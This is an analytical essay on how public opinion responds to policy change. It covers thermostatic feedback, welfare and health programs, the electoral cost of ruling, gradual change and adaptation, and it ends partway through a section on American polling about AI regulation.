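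A program can also become harder to cut even when P* does not change. Net support counts every respondent equally, but a legislator hears much more from the recipient who writes letters than from the taxpayer who mildly prefers a smaller budget. The public would still react to policy, but the government's responsiveness, g, would be lower for cuts than for increases. If g is 0.5 for increases and 0.1 for cuts, a public that wants 20 more gets an increase of 10 within a year, while a public that wants 20 less gets a cut of 2.

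Social Security probably involves both mechanisms. The 1981 letters are evidence for the second, but we can learn little from them about whether the average American's P* had risen.

### How common is it?

Pierson acknowledged that the research consisted mostly of persuasive single cases and could not show how often such feedback occurs. A quarter-century later, Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, collected 65 published studies containing 578 estimates of how a policy affected people's attitudes or political activity. More than half of the estimates for which he could calculate a test statistic were too small to distinguish from chance. The effects he could put on a common scale averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which he considers small.

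Policies had larger effects on political participation than on general political attitudes. That fits Campbell's account, in which the program's most obvious effect was to make recipients politically active. When studies of attitudes toward social policy found an effect, it was more often reinforcing than undermining. But Larsen found no sign that policies had larger effects when people experienced them personally, which is a problem for a theory based on how policies affect their beneficiaries.

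The review can't settle whether policies build their own support or push opinion the other way, as the thermostatic model predicts. Larsen included only studies of individuals, which excluded the research that tracks the whole public's opinion from year to year and provides most of the thermostatic evidence. Most of the included studies surveyed people at only one point in time, so they could not measure how opinion changed after a policy changed.

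Some supporters of American welfare reform hoped it would change public opinion. In 1996 Congress replaced cash aid to poor families with a program that imposed work requirements and time limits. Some Democrats expected that requiring work would remove the stigma of welfare and so make voters more generous toward the poor. Soss and Schram (2006), in *A Public Transformed?*, found that welfare became a less prominent issue but that the reform did little to change the public's willingness to help the poor.

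One explanation is that most Americans never received cash welfare. Soss and Schram expect policies to affect opinion more when people encounter them directly, and most people could know that Congress had "ended welfare" without having any experience that might change their view of recipients. The result doesn't count against the thermostatic model, since willingness to help the poor is closer to P* than to R. The public could have kept the same general attitude while wanting somewhat more or less spent.

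### Twenty-one countries

Part of the dispute is over the term "positive feedback," which can mean that people want to keep a program as it is or that they want it to keep growing. In *Beyond Positive and Negative*, Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi sort feedback by direction. It is *accelerating* if expansion creates demand for further expansion, *self-reinforcing* if people want the policy to continue but not to grow, and *self-undermining* if it creates opposition. They also ask whether people respond to the particular program or to the welfare state in general, and whether the response comes soon or after several years.

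They tested this with surveys from 21 rich countries in 1996 and 2006. The surveys asked people whether they wanted more or less government spending in four areas, and warned them that "much more" might mean higher taxes. They divided respondents into 27 groups by age, education and social class, then checked whether the groups' average answers were related to what their government had spent one to five years earlier.

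The table gives their estimates for spending three years earlier, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number means people wanted less additional spending where the government had spent more.

| Area | Response to the area's own budget | Response to total social spending |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | −0.115 (0.037) | −0.055 (0.046) |
| Pensions | −0.006 (0.044) | −0.130 (0.038) |
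| Health | −0.065 (0.035) | −0.042 (0.040) |
| Education | +0.027 (0.032) | +0.134 (0.052) |

Public support for unemployment benefits follows the thermostatic model, and so does support for pensions if people judge them by the size of the whole welfare state. Education shows the opposite pattern, with people wanting more spending on it where total social spending had been high, though the effect was clear only for spending at least three years in the past. Busemeyer and colleagues call this accelerating, long-term feedback. They suggest that established programs such as pensions have less room left to grow, while governments are still expanding areas such as early childhood education.

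I would not rely heavily on the education result. Education spending itself had no clear effect at that lag, so the result doesn't show that spending on schools makes people want more of it. People in a country that has already paid for good pensions and hospitals may want education to be the next priority. The result also disappeared when the researchers dropped groups of fewer than twenty people. Countries that spent heavily three years ago usually spent heavily last year too, so two rounds of surveys can't really separate a slow response from a quick one.

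The term "self-undermining" can also mislead. Busemeyer and colleagues apply it to any negative estimate, but they acknowledge that people who want less *additional* spending may be happy with a generous program. In the thermostatic model, people whose government has reached P*, their preferred level of policy, will resist both expansion and cuts, which is also how Busemeyer and colleagues define self-reinforcing feedback. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a single survey whether a policy gave people what they already wanted or changed what they wanted.

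Public opinion may push back against recent policy changes while a country's institutions slowly shape what its people regard as the proper role of government. Similarly, opinion may move against a court ruling at first and toward it later.

### The Affordable Care Act

Since Obama's Affordable Care Act passed, it has had a troubled start, faced an attempted repeal, and been expanded and then cut. It subsidized private insurance, paid states to extend Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and penalized most people who went without coverage.

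Support for a government role in health care fell during the fight over the law, which looks thermostatic. But most of the new coverage did not begin until 2014, almost four years after Obama signed the law in March 2010, so people were responding to the decision and the argument over it. Pierson observes that politicians like to deliver benefits early and costs late. The health law came closer to the opposite. In those four years it had energetic opponents and relatively few beneficiaries, and when the insurance marketplaces opened in October 2013, the federal website barely worked. Some people also learned that insurers were canceling their existing plans.

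In 2017 Donald Trump and a Republican Congress tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Ruy Teixeira found that supporters of the law then outnumbered opponents for the first time since 2010, and that the Republican replacements were generally unpopular. Busemeyer and colleagues, who cite his analysis, treat this as strong support for self-reinforcing feedback.

The evidence is weaker than that, because the same analysis found Americans moving in a liberal direction on trade and social spending too, so the law may have shared in a general swing against the new president. The timing is also ambiguous. If coverage alone had won people over, support should have grown steadily from 2014, and it could have happened to pass 50% in 2017. But the threat of repeal also changed what people were comparing the law with. Someone who wanted a single public insurer for everyone could disapprove of Obama's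 law in 2013 and defend it in 2017 without any change in P*, because the alternative was now repeal.

Later events are better evidence of entrenchment. The Senate rejected repeal in July 2017. Congress made the subsidies larger under Joe Biden, yet support for a government role in health care kept rising. If the public were thermostatic with a fixed P*, that support should have been falling by then. The pandemic could also have raised P*, so the law may not explain the whole increase.

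The law's subsidies and Medicaid expansion survived, but in December 2017 Congress abolished the penalty for going uninsured, which had cost some people money without giving anyone a benefit they could easily see.

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 differ from the one in 2017 because policy changed. In July 2025 Trump signed a law that reduced future federal spending on Medicaid and set work requirements for many of the adults covered by the expansion. The larger subsidies lapsed at the end of the year, after a long government shutdown over whether to renew them. Both theories predict that cuts like these will increase demand for public coverage, so an increase would not show which theory is right. Comparing people who lost a subsidy with similar people who never had one would be more informative, as would checking whether demand falls if Congress restores the money.

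The cuts also show that having millions of beneficiaries does not make a program safe. Congress had made the larger subsidies temporary, so opponents could end them by doing nothing. States did not have to apply the Medicaid work requirements until January 2027, after the midterm elections, which made it harder for voters to connect lost coverage with the politicians who voted for the requirements.

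### What tips the balance

Visible benefits help a program only if the right people see them. Pierson draws on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, who argued that voters respond to a policy when they notice its effects and can trace them to the government, and then to particular politicians. But a thermostatic response also depends on visibility. People who receive a pension every month are regularly reminded of what they could lose, while everyone else learns from a well-publicized increase in the pensions budget that the government has done more.

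So it matters how a program distributes its gains and costs. Recipients who have a lot at stake and know one another through a trade or neighborhood are more likely to organize than scattered people who each gain a little. The same is true of those who pay. Pierson notes that the American regulations of the early 1970s applied across many industries at once, which led companies to form or revive joint lobbies against them. Civil War pensions led veterans to organize for better benefits, but they also led middle-class reformers, who saw the pensions as a patronage scandal, to resist new federal social programs for decades.

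Recipients' interest in a program becomes apparent when someone threatens to remove it, as happened in 1981. Before a program starts, many of the people it will help don't know that it will help them, and the cost is easier to picture than the benefit. Once it is in place, repeal means taking something away from identifiable people. A majority can therefore oppose creating a program and later oppose abolishing it, without much change in what people think government should do in general.

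As a program ages, it builds up commitments that are expensive to reverse, whatever the public thinks. Social Security uses today's contributions to pay today's pensioners. Switching to private accounts would make current workers pay twice, once for their parents' retirement and once for their own. Pierson argues that this made large-scale privatization infeasible for Reagan. Margaret Thatcher wanted a similar change in Britain and largely got it, because Britain had changed governments so often in the 1960s and 1970s that its earnings-related pension had not had time to mature.

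## Once opinion shifts, do voters and governments correct the course?

A shift in public opinion can change policy in two ways. Politicians can adjust while in office, or voters can replace them. The fear of losing office gives politicians a reason to adjust, and a government that does so in time may never face an angry electorate.

### How closely governments follow opinion

In *Patterns of Representation* (2004), Wlezien found that American spending followed public opinion in much the same areas where the public responded to spending. One reason is that these areas are more salient to the public. Another is that polls are a better guide to what people want when people know roughly what the government has done.

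How closely policy follows public opinion also seems to depend on a country's institutions. According to Wlezien and Soroka, policy follows opinion more closely in the United States than in Britain or Canada, partly because Congress has changed presidents' proposals to bring them closer to public opinion.

A 2012 study compared support for government spending in 16 countries with spending growth the following year. Where net support was 10 points higher, spending grew by an extra 0.7 percentage points. Accounting for economic growth and public debt reduced the estimate to 0.4, which could plausibly be due to chance.

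They then let the estimate vary with the number of parties in parliament and with how much the executive dominates the legislature. The table shows how many percentage points more spending grows when net support is 10 points higher. Asterisks mark estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Parties in parliament | Weak executive | Medium | Dominant executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 1.42 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
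| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50* | −0.14* |
| Many | 0.25* | −0.08* | −0.72* |

The United States and Britain both have few parties, but the executive is weak in the United States and dominant in Britain. Israel and Italy have many parties and weak executives. No country in the data combined many parties with a dominant executive, so the figure in the bottom right corner is an extrapolation. The pattern is also fragile, because Wlezien and Soroka estimated eight numbers from 28 observations, and neither institutional feature had a reliable effect unless the equation included both.

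McGann, Dellepiane‐Avellaneda and Bartle (2023), in *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections*, reached the opposite conclusion about countries with many parties. They compared Britain with the Netherlands, where proportional elections produce coalition governments. For each year since the 1970s, they estimated the public's mood on taxes and spending, and measured policy by non-defense spending as a share of national income. When mood moved one standard deviation to the left for a year, spending as a share of national income rose over the next four years by 0.96 percentage points in the Netherlands and 0.44 in Britain.

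In Britain, the governing party affected spending more than public opinion did. When opinion was neutral, spending fell by 0.89 points a year under Conservative governments and rose by 0.63 points a year under Labour. A public that wanted more spending could slow Conservative cuts, but the cuts stopped only when the public mood was about two standard deviations left of center. McGann and colleagues find that it had moved that far by 1990, after Margaret Thatcher's governments had cut spending as a share of national income for a decade. They call this "overshooting", because policy keeps moving long after the public has turned against it.

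Timing may explain the disagreement about coalitions. Dutch policy responded mainly after three years, because major reforms there involve long negotiations among parties, unions and employers. In the first year, the estimated response was only 0.22 in the Netherlands (standard error 0.26), compared with 0.77 in Britain (standard error 0.35). Wlezien and Soroka looked only one year ahead, so their test would have made Britain seem responsive and the Netherlands unresponsive.

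In the Dutch case, the public may have been following politicians as well as leading them, because all three main parties argued in the early 1990s that disability insurance needed reform. In the British case, mood no longer had a significant effect on policy when McGann and colleagues extended the data back to 1948.

A second legislative chamber can also make policy less responsive to opinion. In *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, Ezrow, Fenzl and Hellwig studied 15 European countries, comparing the median voter's position on a ten-point left-right scale with an index of how generous unemployment insurance, sick pay and pensions were. Where one chamber dominated, their estimates imply that if the median voter moved 0.2 points to the left, the index would rise by about 0.2 the next year and by 2.3 eventually. Half of that rise would take about eight years. Where the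 second chamber was strong, they found no reliable response.

They tested this within Belgium, where a constitutional reform in the 1990s shifted power from the senate to the lower house. Social policy followed opinion more closely afterward. Ezrow and colleagues class the two Dutch chambers as equally powerful, which should make Dutch policy unresponsive, but McGann and colleagues found it highly responsive. The studies measured both opinion and policy differently. People can want more spending without placing themselves further to the left, and total spending can change while the rules for sick pay stay the same.

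A strong second chamber may slow a government that is trying to follow public opinion, but it can also help voters who want less change by slowing a government that is moving away from what the public wants.

### What governing parties lose at elections

The cost of ruling is the share of the vote that governing parties tend to lose just by being in office. Nannestad and Paldam (1999) measured it in *The Cost of Ruling* using 282 elections in 19 established democracies over about fifty years, and concluded that an average government loses about 2.25 percentage points over a normal term.

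Individual results vary much more than that. In parliamentary systems the standard deviation was about 4.5 points, which implies that roughly three governments in ten gain votes. The averages also differ between countries.

| Country | Average change in the government's vote (points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | +0.67 | 5.06 |
| Norway | −0.42 | 3.72 |
| United Kingdom | −1.91 | 4.20 |
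| United States (presidential elections) | −2.50 | 10.99 |
| Canada | −4.02 | 9.78 |
| Luxembourg | −5.39 | 3.37 |

With only 8 to 21 elections in each country, the differences between the averages could be due to chance. The change over time is clearer, with governments losing around 2 points on average until the late 1980s and about 5 points in the 1990s.

Governments also lose more the longer they last. Those in office for less than two years lost under 1 point on average, and those in office for more than four years lost 6. Part of this gap exists because prime ministers often call early elections when they are doing well in the polls. Averages can also hide sudden losses. In *A cruise-and-crash model of the cost of ruling*, Cuzán and Heggen (2025) accept that parties lose 2 to 3 points per term on average but argue that this gives a false impression of gradual decline.

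One explanation for the cost of ruling is that opposition parties promise too much. A party can win by making incompatible promises to different groups, such as lower taxes for one and better services for another. Once in office it has to choose, and the groups it disappoints stop supporting it. Nannestad and Paldam doubt this explanation because it would mean that a similar fraction of voters is fooled in every country at every election.

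They prefer an explanation based on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In typical studies, a government gains only about a third as many votes from an improvement in the economy as it loses from an equal deterioration. Suppose a government gains 1 point from falling inflation and loses 3 from an equally large rise in unemployment. Its mixed record loses it 2 points overall.

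Policy overshoot is a third possibility. In *A rational voter explanation of the cost of ruling* (1995), Martin Paldam and Peter Skott consider voters whose views fall between two parties. A voter near the midpoint finds the left-wing party too far left and the right-wing party too far right, so alternating between them keeps policy closer to what that voter wants. If 7% of voters fall between the parties and the middle third of that group switches at every election, each government loses about 2.3 percentage points. Stevenson (2002) showed that a more general version of the model also predicts larger losses for governments that have been in power longer.

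Governments may also come to look less capable. Green and Jennings studied how voters judge parties' competence and found that governments lose their reputation for competence as well as their support.

The lost votes are a response to the direction of policy only if voters left because policy went further than they wanted. If loss aversion is the cause, a government could leave policy exactly where the public wants it and still lose votes.

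### Do voters punish governments for going too far?

Wlezien tested the overshoot explanation on American presidential elections in *Policy (Mis)Representation and the Cost of Ruling* (2017). He found that the longer a party holds the White House, the further policy moves in that party's direction, and that the size of this movement affects the vote. According to FORRT's entry of the same title in a database of replications, each major law beyond the number expected from the public's policy mood lowers the vote for the president's party by 0.29 points, so four extra laws lower it by about 1 point.

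Other researchers reproduced that figure from Wlezien's data, which rules out a calculation error. The sample is small, though, because estimates of policy mood begin in 1952 and the study can cover at most sixteen elections. Grossmann and Wlezien did find a similar penalty in congressional elections since 1948.

The policy penalty is modest, and Wlezien found that the economy matters more. British elections show how a party can keep winning while policy moves away from the public. In the 1980s, many British voters wanted more public spending but did not trust Labour to run the country. McGann and colleagues estimate that a leftward shift of one standard deviation in mood adds 1.9 points to Labour's lead over the Conservatives, while a shift of one standard deviation in the parties' relative competence, as voters see it, moves the lead by nearly 7 points.

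### The midterm elections of 2026

Midterm elections let Americans respond to a president after two years, and the president's party usually loses support. Several explanations for this loss do not depend on what the president has done. Knight (2014), in *An Econometric Evaluation of Competing Explanations for The Midterm Gap*, compares three: a preference for the opposition in midterm years, changes in who votes, and the return of voters' ideology to its usual balance after the presidential election. Patty (2004), in *The Behavioral Foundations of the Midterm Effect*, argues that loss aversion makes the president's opponents more likely to vote.

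Policy plays a larger role in other explanations. Weber argues in *Voice and Balancing in US Congressional Elections* that some centrist voters strengthen the opposition in Congress to limit the president's effect on policy. Others use the midterm to show dissatisfaction, without necessarily wanting the other party's policies.

Republicans went into the November 3, 2026 elections holding the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The thermostatic model and all these other explanations predict that a party in that position will lose votes. We therefore cannot tell from the national swing which explanation is right, or how much of any loss was due to policy.

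The polls before the election are more informative because they covered particular issues. Gallup found that support for hiring significantly more border agents fell as enforcement grew, as the thermostatic model predicts. To find out whether Republicans lost votes because of such shifts, researchers could compare 2026 with midterms under presidents who changed policy less, allowing for the economy and the president's popularity. They could also interview the same voters before and after a policy change to see whether those who thought it had gone too far were the ones who switched parties.

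### Whose opinion counts?

Martin Gilens objects that American government follows the wishes of the well-off. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), he compared survey answers about roughly 1,800 proposed policy changes with what the government then did. When the well-off disagreed with people on middle or low incomes, policy was related to the preferences of the well-off but hardly at all to those of the others. In a 2014 article with Benjamin Page, he found that when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

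Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), using the same data. Majorities of the rich and the middle class disagreed on only 185 of 1,779 proposals. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. This is good evidence that the rich do not usually defeat a middle-class majority, but the comparison leaves out the poor and treats a 51% majority the same as a 75% majority.

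Gilens's findings are compatible with a working thermostatic loop. Richer and poorer Americans mostly change their minds in the same direction at the same time, so a government that responded only to the well-off would often move policy the way everyone else wanted too. Policy could still settle at a level that poorer people find far too low. This is most likely on welfare, where rich and poor disagree most and where Wlezien and Soroka accept that poorer citizens may be less well represented.

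### Do voters punish the right things?

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters often punish governments for events no government controls, including droughts and floods. In their best-known example, sharks killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916, and President Woodrow Wilson lost an estimated 3 points in the state's beach counties that November. They also argue that voters judge the economy mainly by the last few months before an election, which is a poor measure of how well a government has managed it.

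Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall checked the shark example in 2018, using fatal attacks and presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little evidence that shark attacks reduced presidents' votes. That weakens the most memorable case but does not refute the argument about the economy. Wlezien's results partly counter that argument, because policy had its own effect on the presidential vote, though a smaller one than the economy's.

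Elections can limit how far policy drifts even when voters choose for poor reasons. A government that loses an election because of a drought is still replaced by a party with different policies. But the change may come ten years too late, or just after the government has started doing what the public wants. And if both parties support a policy, replacing one with the other will not correct it.

### What an election result cannot do

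Voters choose between parties, not individual policies, so politicians can easily misread a defeat. Suppose a government has a policy on each of three issues, and people vote against it if they disagree with at least two of those policies.

| Share of voters | Taxes | Health | Immigration | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Agree | Agree | Agree | For the government |
| 20% | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Against |
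| 20% | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Against |
| 20% | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Against |

A government can lose an election by 60% to 40% even though 60% of voters agree with it on each of three issues. If the new government then reverses all three policies, it will go against the majority each time. It could discover this mistake only from evidence about each issue, such as polling.

Voters give a clearer instruction through a ballot measure because they are voting on a particular law. But a single measure can still combine separate questions, as Missouri's abortion amendment did in November 2026.

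Voting out a government also leaves its laws, contracts and sales in place. A new government needs the votes to repeal a law, and by then people may depend on it. Thatcher's governments sold public housing and state-owned companies. Labour won the 1997 election after promising to honor the Conservatives' spending plans, and spending started to rise as a share of national income only in 2001. By 2010 Labour had raised it to about the same share as in the 1970s, but higher spending did not return the houses or companies to public ownership.

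## Can the public notice change that comes in small steps?

Polls and elections can correct a policy only if people think it has changed. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that even experts can miss a large change, because each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. He called this problem "shifting baselines". Suppose a stock shrinks by a fifth during each scientist's career. After three careers about half the fish are gone, but nobody has seen a loss of more than a fifth.

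Something similar can happen within one person's lifetime. In reference-point adaptation, what people regard as normal drifts toward what they have recently experienced. If this also shifts the amount of policy they want, P*, it weakens the thermostatic response.

### What adaptation does to the model

Suppose policy and P* both start at 100. Policy then rises by d points a year, and each year P* closes a fraction k of the gap that existed the year before:

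```
this year's gap = (1 − k) × last year's gap + d
```

The gap grows until the yearly adaptation, k times the gap, equals the yearly rise, d, so the gap settles at d/k. With d = 1 and k = 0.2, that is 5 points.

| Year | Policy | P* if people adapt | R if people adapt | R if P* stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 101 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 105 | 101.6 | −3.4 | −5 |
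| 10 | 110 | 105.5 | −4.5 | −10 |
| 50 | 150 | 145 | −5 | −50 |

After 50 years policy has moved 50 points, but the public wants only 5 points less of it. If P* were fixed, it would want 50 points less. In the long run, how much less the public wants depends on how fast policy is moving, not how far it has gone. These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate of how quickly any real public adapts.

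The table also describes a government that ignores opinion. Suppose instead that each year the government moves policy back by half of the previous year's gap (g = 0.5), while something else keeps pushing policy up by 1 point. If P* is fixed, policy stops rising once it is 2 points above P*. If people adapt, the gap settles at d/(k + g), or about 1.4 points, but policy still climbs about 15 points in 50 years, so the government's response slows the drift without stopping it.

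### Thresholds

If policy jumps by 50 points in a single year, an adapting public wants 50 points less at first, 16 less after five years and 5 less after ten. With adaptation alone, moving the same distance one point at a time produces as much total discontent, added up over the years until the gap closes, but spreads it more thinly.

The result changes if people respond only to gaps above a threshold, say 10 points, because a smaller grievance isn't worth a letter or a changed vote. The slow rise never opens a gap of more than 5 points, so it draws no response. The jump opens a gap that is still above 10 points seven years later. In general, policy can rise without a response at any pace up to k times the threshold, which here is 2 points a year, or 100 points in 50 years. Without adaptation, a threshold would only delay the response, since a gap that grows by 1 point a year reaches 10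 points within a decade.

Economists have found something like a threshold above which people pay more attention to inflation. *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges (Revised)* (Pfäuti, 2025) estimates that Americans' attention to inflation doubles once inflation exceeds 4% a year. It measures attention by how far people revise their expectations when inflation surprises them. The earlier version, *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (2023), puts attention on this measure at 0.18 below the threshold and 0.36 above it. *Inflation Thresholds and Inattention*, published by the Boston Fed, finds more signs of inattention in survey answers when inflation is below a threshold between 2% and 4%. Banque de France's *Attention to inflation depends on its level* (2024) reports that mentions of inflation in the press and on social media did not vary with the inflation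 rate while it was low.

Inflation of 3% a year doubles prices in about 24 years without crossing Pfäuti's threshold. But people still gave inflation some attention below the threshold, though less than above it, so the all-or-nothing threshold in the example is too sharp. Slow change probably produces a weak signal more often than no signal.

### How the unusual becomes normal

The best measurements of how quickly people's sense of what is normal changes come from research on weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analyzed 2.18 billion tweets that Americans posted between 2014 and 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county and week, then compared the counts with how far local temperatures over the previous 15 years had departed from the 1981–1990 average.

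People commented more on cold weather when it was unusually cold for the place and time of year, but they stopped doing so once their county had had such cold for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat stopped drawing extra comment even sooner, although that estimate was less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

When temperatures rise steadily, such a baseline lags by a fixed number of years, so the gap between the two stops growing, as in the formula. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections for this century under very high emissions. Projected temperatures rose far above those of 1981–2010 but stayed only slightly above the shifting baseline. In about a quarter of years, the weather was cooler than people would have come to expect.

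But people still disliked extreme temperatures. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure. In the model's terms, people's expectations had changed but their preferences had not. This differs from the adaptation in the formula, where P* itself changes. It is also easier to reverse, because someone who still dislikes a change may object again when reminded of it.

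The tweets cover less than three years, so the estimates compare places and seasons with different temperature histories rather than follow people as they adapted. Remarking on the cold is also very different from wanting a policy. However, in a preliminary test, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how warm a county had been relative to the shifting baseline, even after controlling for its warming since the 1980s.

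People's standards can shift within a single sitting. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students started calling purple dots blue, and participants in a later version did so even when paid to be consistent. When threatening faces became rare, people judged milder faces threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

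If officials reduce a problem but people start counting milder cases, the public might overlook the government's success, and demand for action will not fall, contrary to the thermostatic model's prediction. Levari and colleagues also found the reverse effect: students called fewer dots blue when blue dots became common. By analogy, people surrounded by intrusive rules might stop counting the mild ones as intrusive, but the researchers tested that direction only with dots.

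The experiments give less support to the idea that slowness hides a change. Blue dots had the same effect whether they became rare abruptly or gradually. The direction of the effect may also depend on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most visual search experiments people become *less* willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare.

### Small steps that people do notice

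Budgets often change by only a few percent a year, yet Wlezien found that public opinion still responds to changes in defense spending. But he fitted a straight line, which assumes that small changes affect opinion in proportion to their size. His fifteen years of data could not show whether changes below some threshold affect opinion at all.

The steady rise in demand that his equation shows could also come partly from Americans getting used to growing budgets.

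Small steps can also add up in people's minds. In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung 2025), 4,234 Americans read about an imaginary governor who shared their party and policy views. The governor took six actions, set three months apart, and after each one people said whether they would vote to remove the governor from office. Some read about six violations of democratic norms, ordered from the mildest (a limit on outside funding for election offices) to the worst (a plan to abolish the bipartisan election commission). Others read about the same six in reverse order. A comparison group read about controversial but not undemocratic actions.

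| Share who had voted for removal at least once (%) | After one action | After two | After all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest violation first | 30 | 46 | 81–82 |
| Worst violation first | 52 | 68 | 81–82 |
| Controversial but democratic actions | – | – | 60 |

Starting with the mildest violation delayed votes to remove the governor but did not reduce the share of people who eventually voted for removal. People therefore seem to have added up the violations rather than adapting to each one before judging the next. A governor whose violations followed no clear order did about as well as one who built up slowly, so the advantage may come mainly from not starting with the worst violation.

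But Yeung told everyone about every step, in neutral language and within a few minutes. People usually miss gradual change mainly because steps go unreported and they forget earlier ones, and this design removed both obstacles. The violations were also close in severity. In an earlier survey, people had rated the mildest at 50 and the worst at 68 on a scale from 0 to 100, so we can learn little from the experiment about a path from trivial steps to extreme ones.

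People can remember old prices for a long time and judge new ones against them. Few shopping trips in 2021 and 2022 brought a dramatic price increase, yet Americans remained gloomy about the economy long after inflation had fallen from around 9% to around 3%. Morris (2026), in *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck*, argues that they are reacting to the level of prices, which never came back down, rather than to the current rate of inflation.

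*The way we were*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), supports this with a model that predicts consumer sentiment from inflation, unemployment, stock returns and consumer spending. The model worked well for 1990–2019, then predicted a far better mood than people reported. Adding how far prices had risen above their 2014–19 trend closed this gap. Adding anything else that got worse in 2021 and stayed worse could have done the same, so the evidence is only suggestive. In *Inflation Irritation*, the economist Paul Krugman raises a further difficulty by asking why sentiment worsened over the past year even as the old prices receded further into the past. His answer, which he calls speculative, is that voters felt deceived by Donald Trump's promises to cut prices.

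Europeans seem to react against rising immigration at first and then slowly get used to it. Claassen and McLaren (2021), in *Does Immigration Produce a Public Backlash or Public Acceptance?*, used more than 4,000 survey results from 30 countries and found that higher immigration first made opinion more negative. Habituation then canceled out the effect, after about one decade for concern about immigration and three for general attitudes toward it. In the example with k = 0.2, nine tenths of a gap would be gone in ten years, so on this evidence attitudes to immigration adapt more slowly. Over thirty years, younger people also replace older ones, so it is hard to say how much any individual adapted. And because Claassen and McLaren estimated opinion for each country and year from scattered polls, their results may be open to the same objections as Claassen's work on democracy.

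### What makes the difference

The SIEPR researchers found no unexplained gloom when they applied their method to the price spike of 1979–80. Americans had by then lived with high inflation since the mid-1960s, whereas the spike of 2021–22 followed decades of low inflation. Two episodes prove little, but they fit the spending studies, which give stronger evidence that people notice departures from the usual pace than that they notice steady growth.

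A gradual change is also easier to notice when it crosses a visible line. For *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and their colleagues showed people one of two charts about an invented town. One plotted its winter temperatures over the years, and the other showed only whether the lake froze each winter. The underlying trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account.

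The climate news site Grist reports that the result held when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures and when they used records from real towns. In a follow-up with about 400 people, those who saw either-or data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it happened. The researchers think this illusion explains much of the effect, though a frozen lake may also mean more to people than a thermometer reading.

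A budget vote or a court ruling works somewhat like the lake chart, because it gives a small change a date and a yes-or-no outcome. A price tag doesn't do this, but it gives shoppers an exact number to remember and compare. Changes that have neither a dated outcome nor an exact number should be harder to notice, and much delegation to AI may be of this kind.

People may see that a clear threshold has been crossed without understanding what has changed. A lake in Princeton, New Jersey, that used to freeze solid most winters inspired the experiments. Liu told Grist that residents had noticed they could skate less often but did not necessarily connect this to the climate. Participants in the experiments did not have to make that connection, because they were asked about climate change directly. They also saw decades of data on one page, which people rarely do in ordinary life. The experiments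 measured how much change people perceived, not whether they wanted anyone to act on it.

### Getting used to a policy or learning to like it

P* can rise even when people have missed nothing. They may have tried a policy and liked it, or they may want more of it as they grow richer, as seems to have happened with welfare.

Researchers could distinguish these cases from a failure to notice by telling a random half of respondents how far policy has moved over several decades and the other half only about the latest step. They could also watch what happens when a government returns policy to its old level for several years.

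| Why demand stayed steady as policy grew | If people learn how far policy has moved | If policy goes back for several years |
|---|---|---|
| They did not notice the growth | They want less policy | They do not ask for the growth back |
| They got used to each new level | Their answers change little | They want it back at first, then adapt again |
| They learned that they like it | Their answers change little | They go on wanting it back |

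The reversal has to last, because loss aversion alone could make people want the policy back at first. Where no government reverses the policy, researchers could compare people who benefit from it with people who only bear its costs. Support based on good experience should grow mainly among the beneficiaries, whereas many people who gain nothing from the policy should also get used to it. Researchers could also compare comment with mood, as Moore and colleagues did. If a policy still makes people's lives worse in ways they dislike, the fact that they no longer mention it does not mean they approve.

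## Are attitudes toward AI already showing a thermostatic response?

Most Americans want more AI regulation than they have, and that demand seems to have grown since 2025. The growth could be a thermostatic response, in which demand rises when the government loosens the rules and falls when it tightens them. It could also come from rising worry, which raises the preferred level of regulation, P*, whatever the government does.

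Pollsters can't test for a thermostatic response by asking whether people are concerned about AI, because someone can stay just as concerned after the rules get stricter. It is better to ask whether there is too much or too little regulation. If worry is growing, though, demand for regulation will rise after the government loosens the rules even if nobody noticed the change. A fall in demand soon after the rules tighten would be more convincing, because growing worry would push demand up.

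### Do Americans want more regulation than before?

At least three American pollsters have asked such a question more than once. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked it in polls about a year apart. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from two surveys four months apart, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares October 2026 with the previous December.

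| Question | Date | Want more (%) | Want less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the government "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not"? (Quinnipiac University) | April 2025 | 69 | Not an option |
| | March 2026 | 74 | Not an option |
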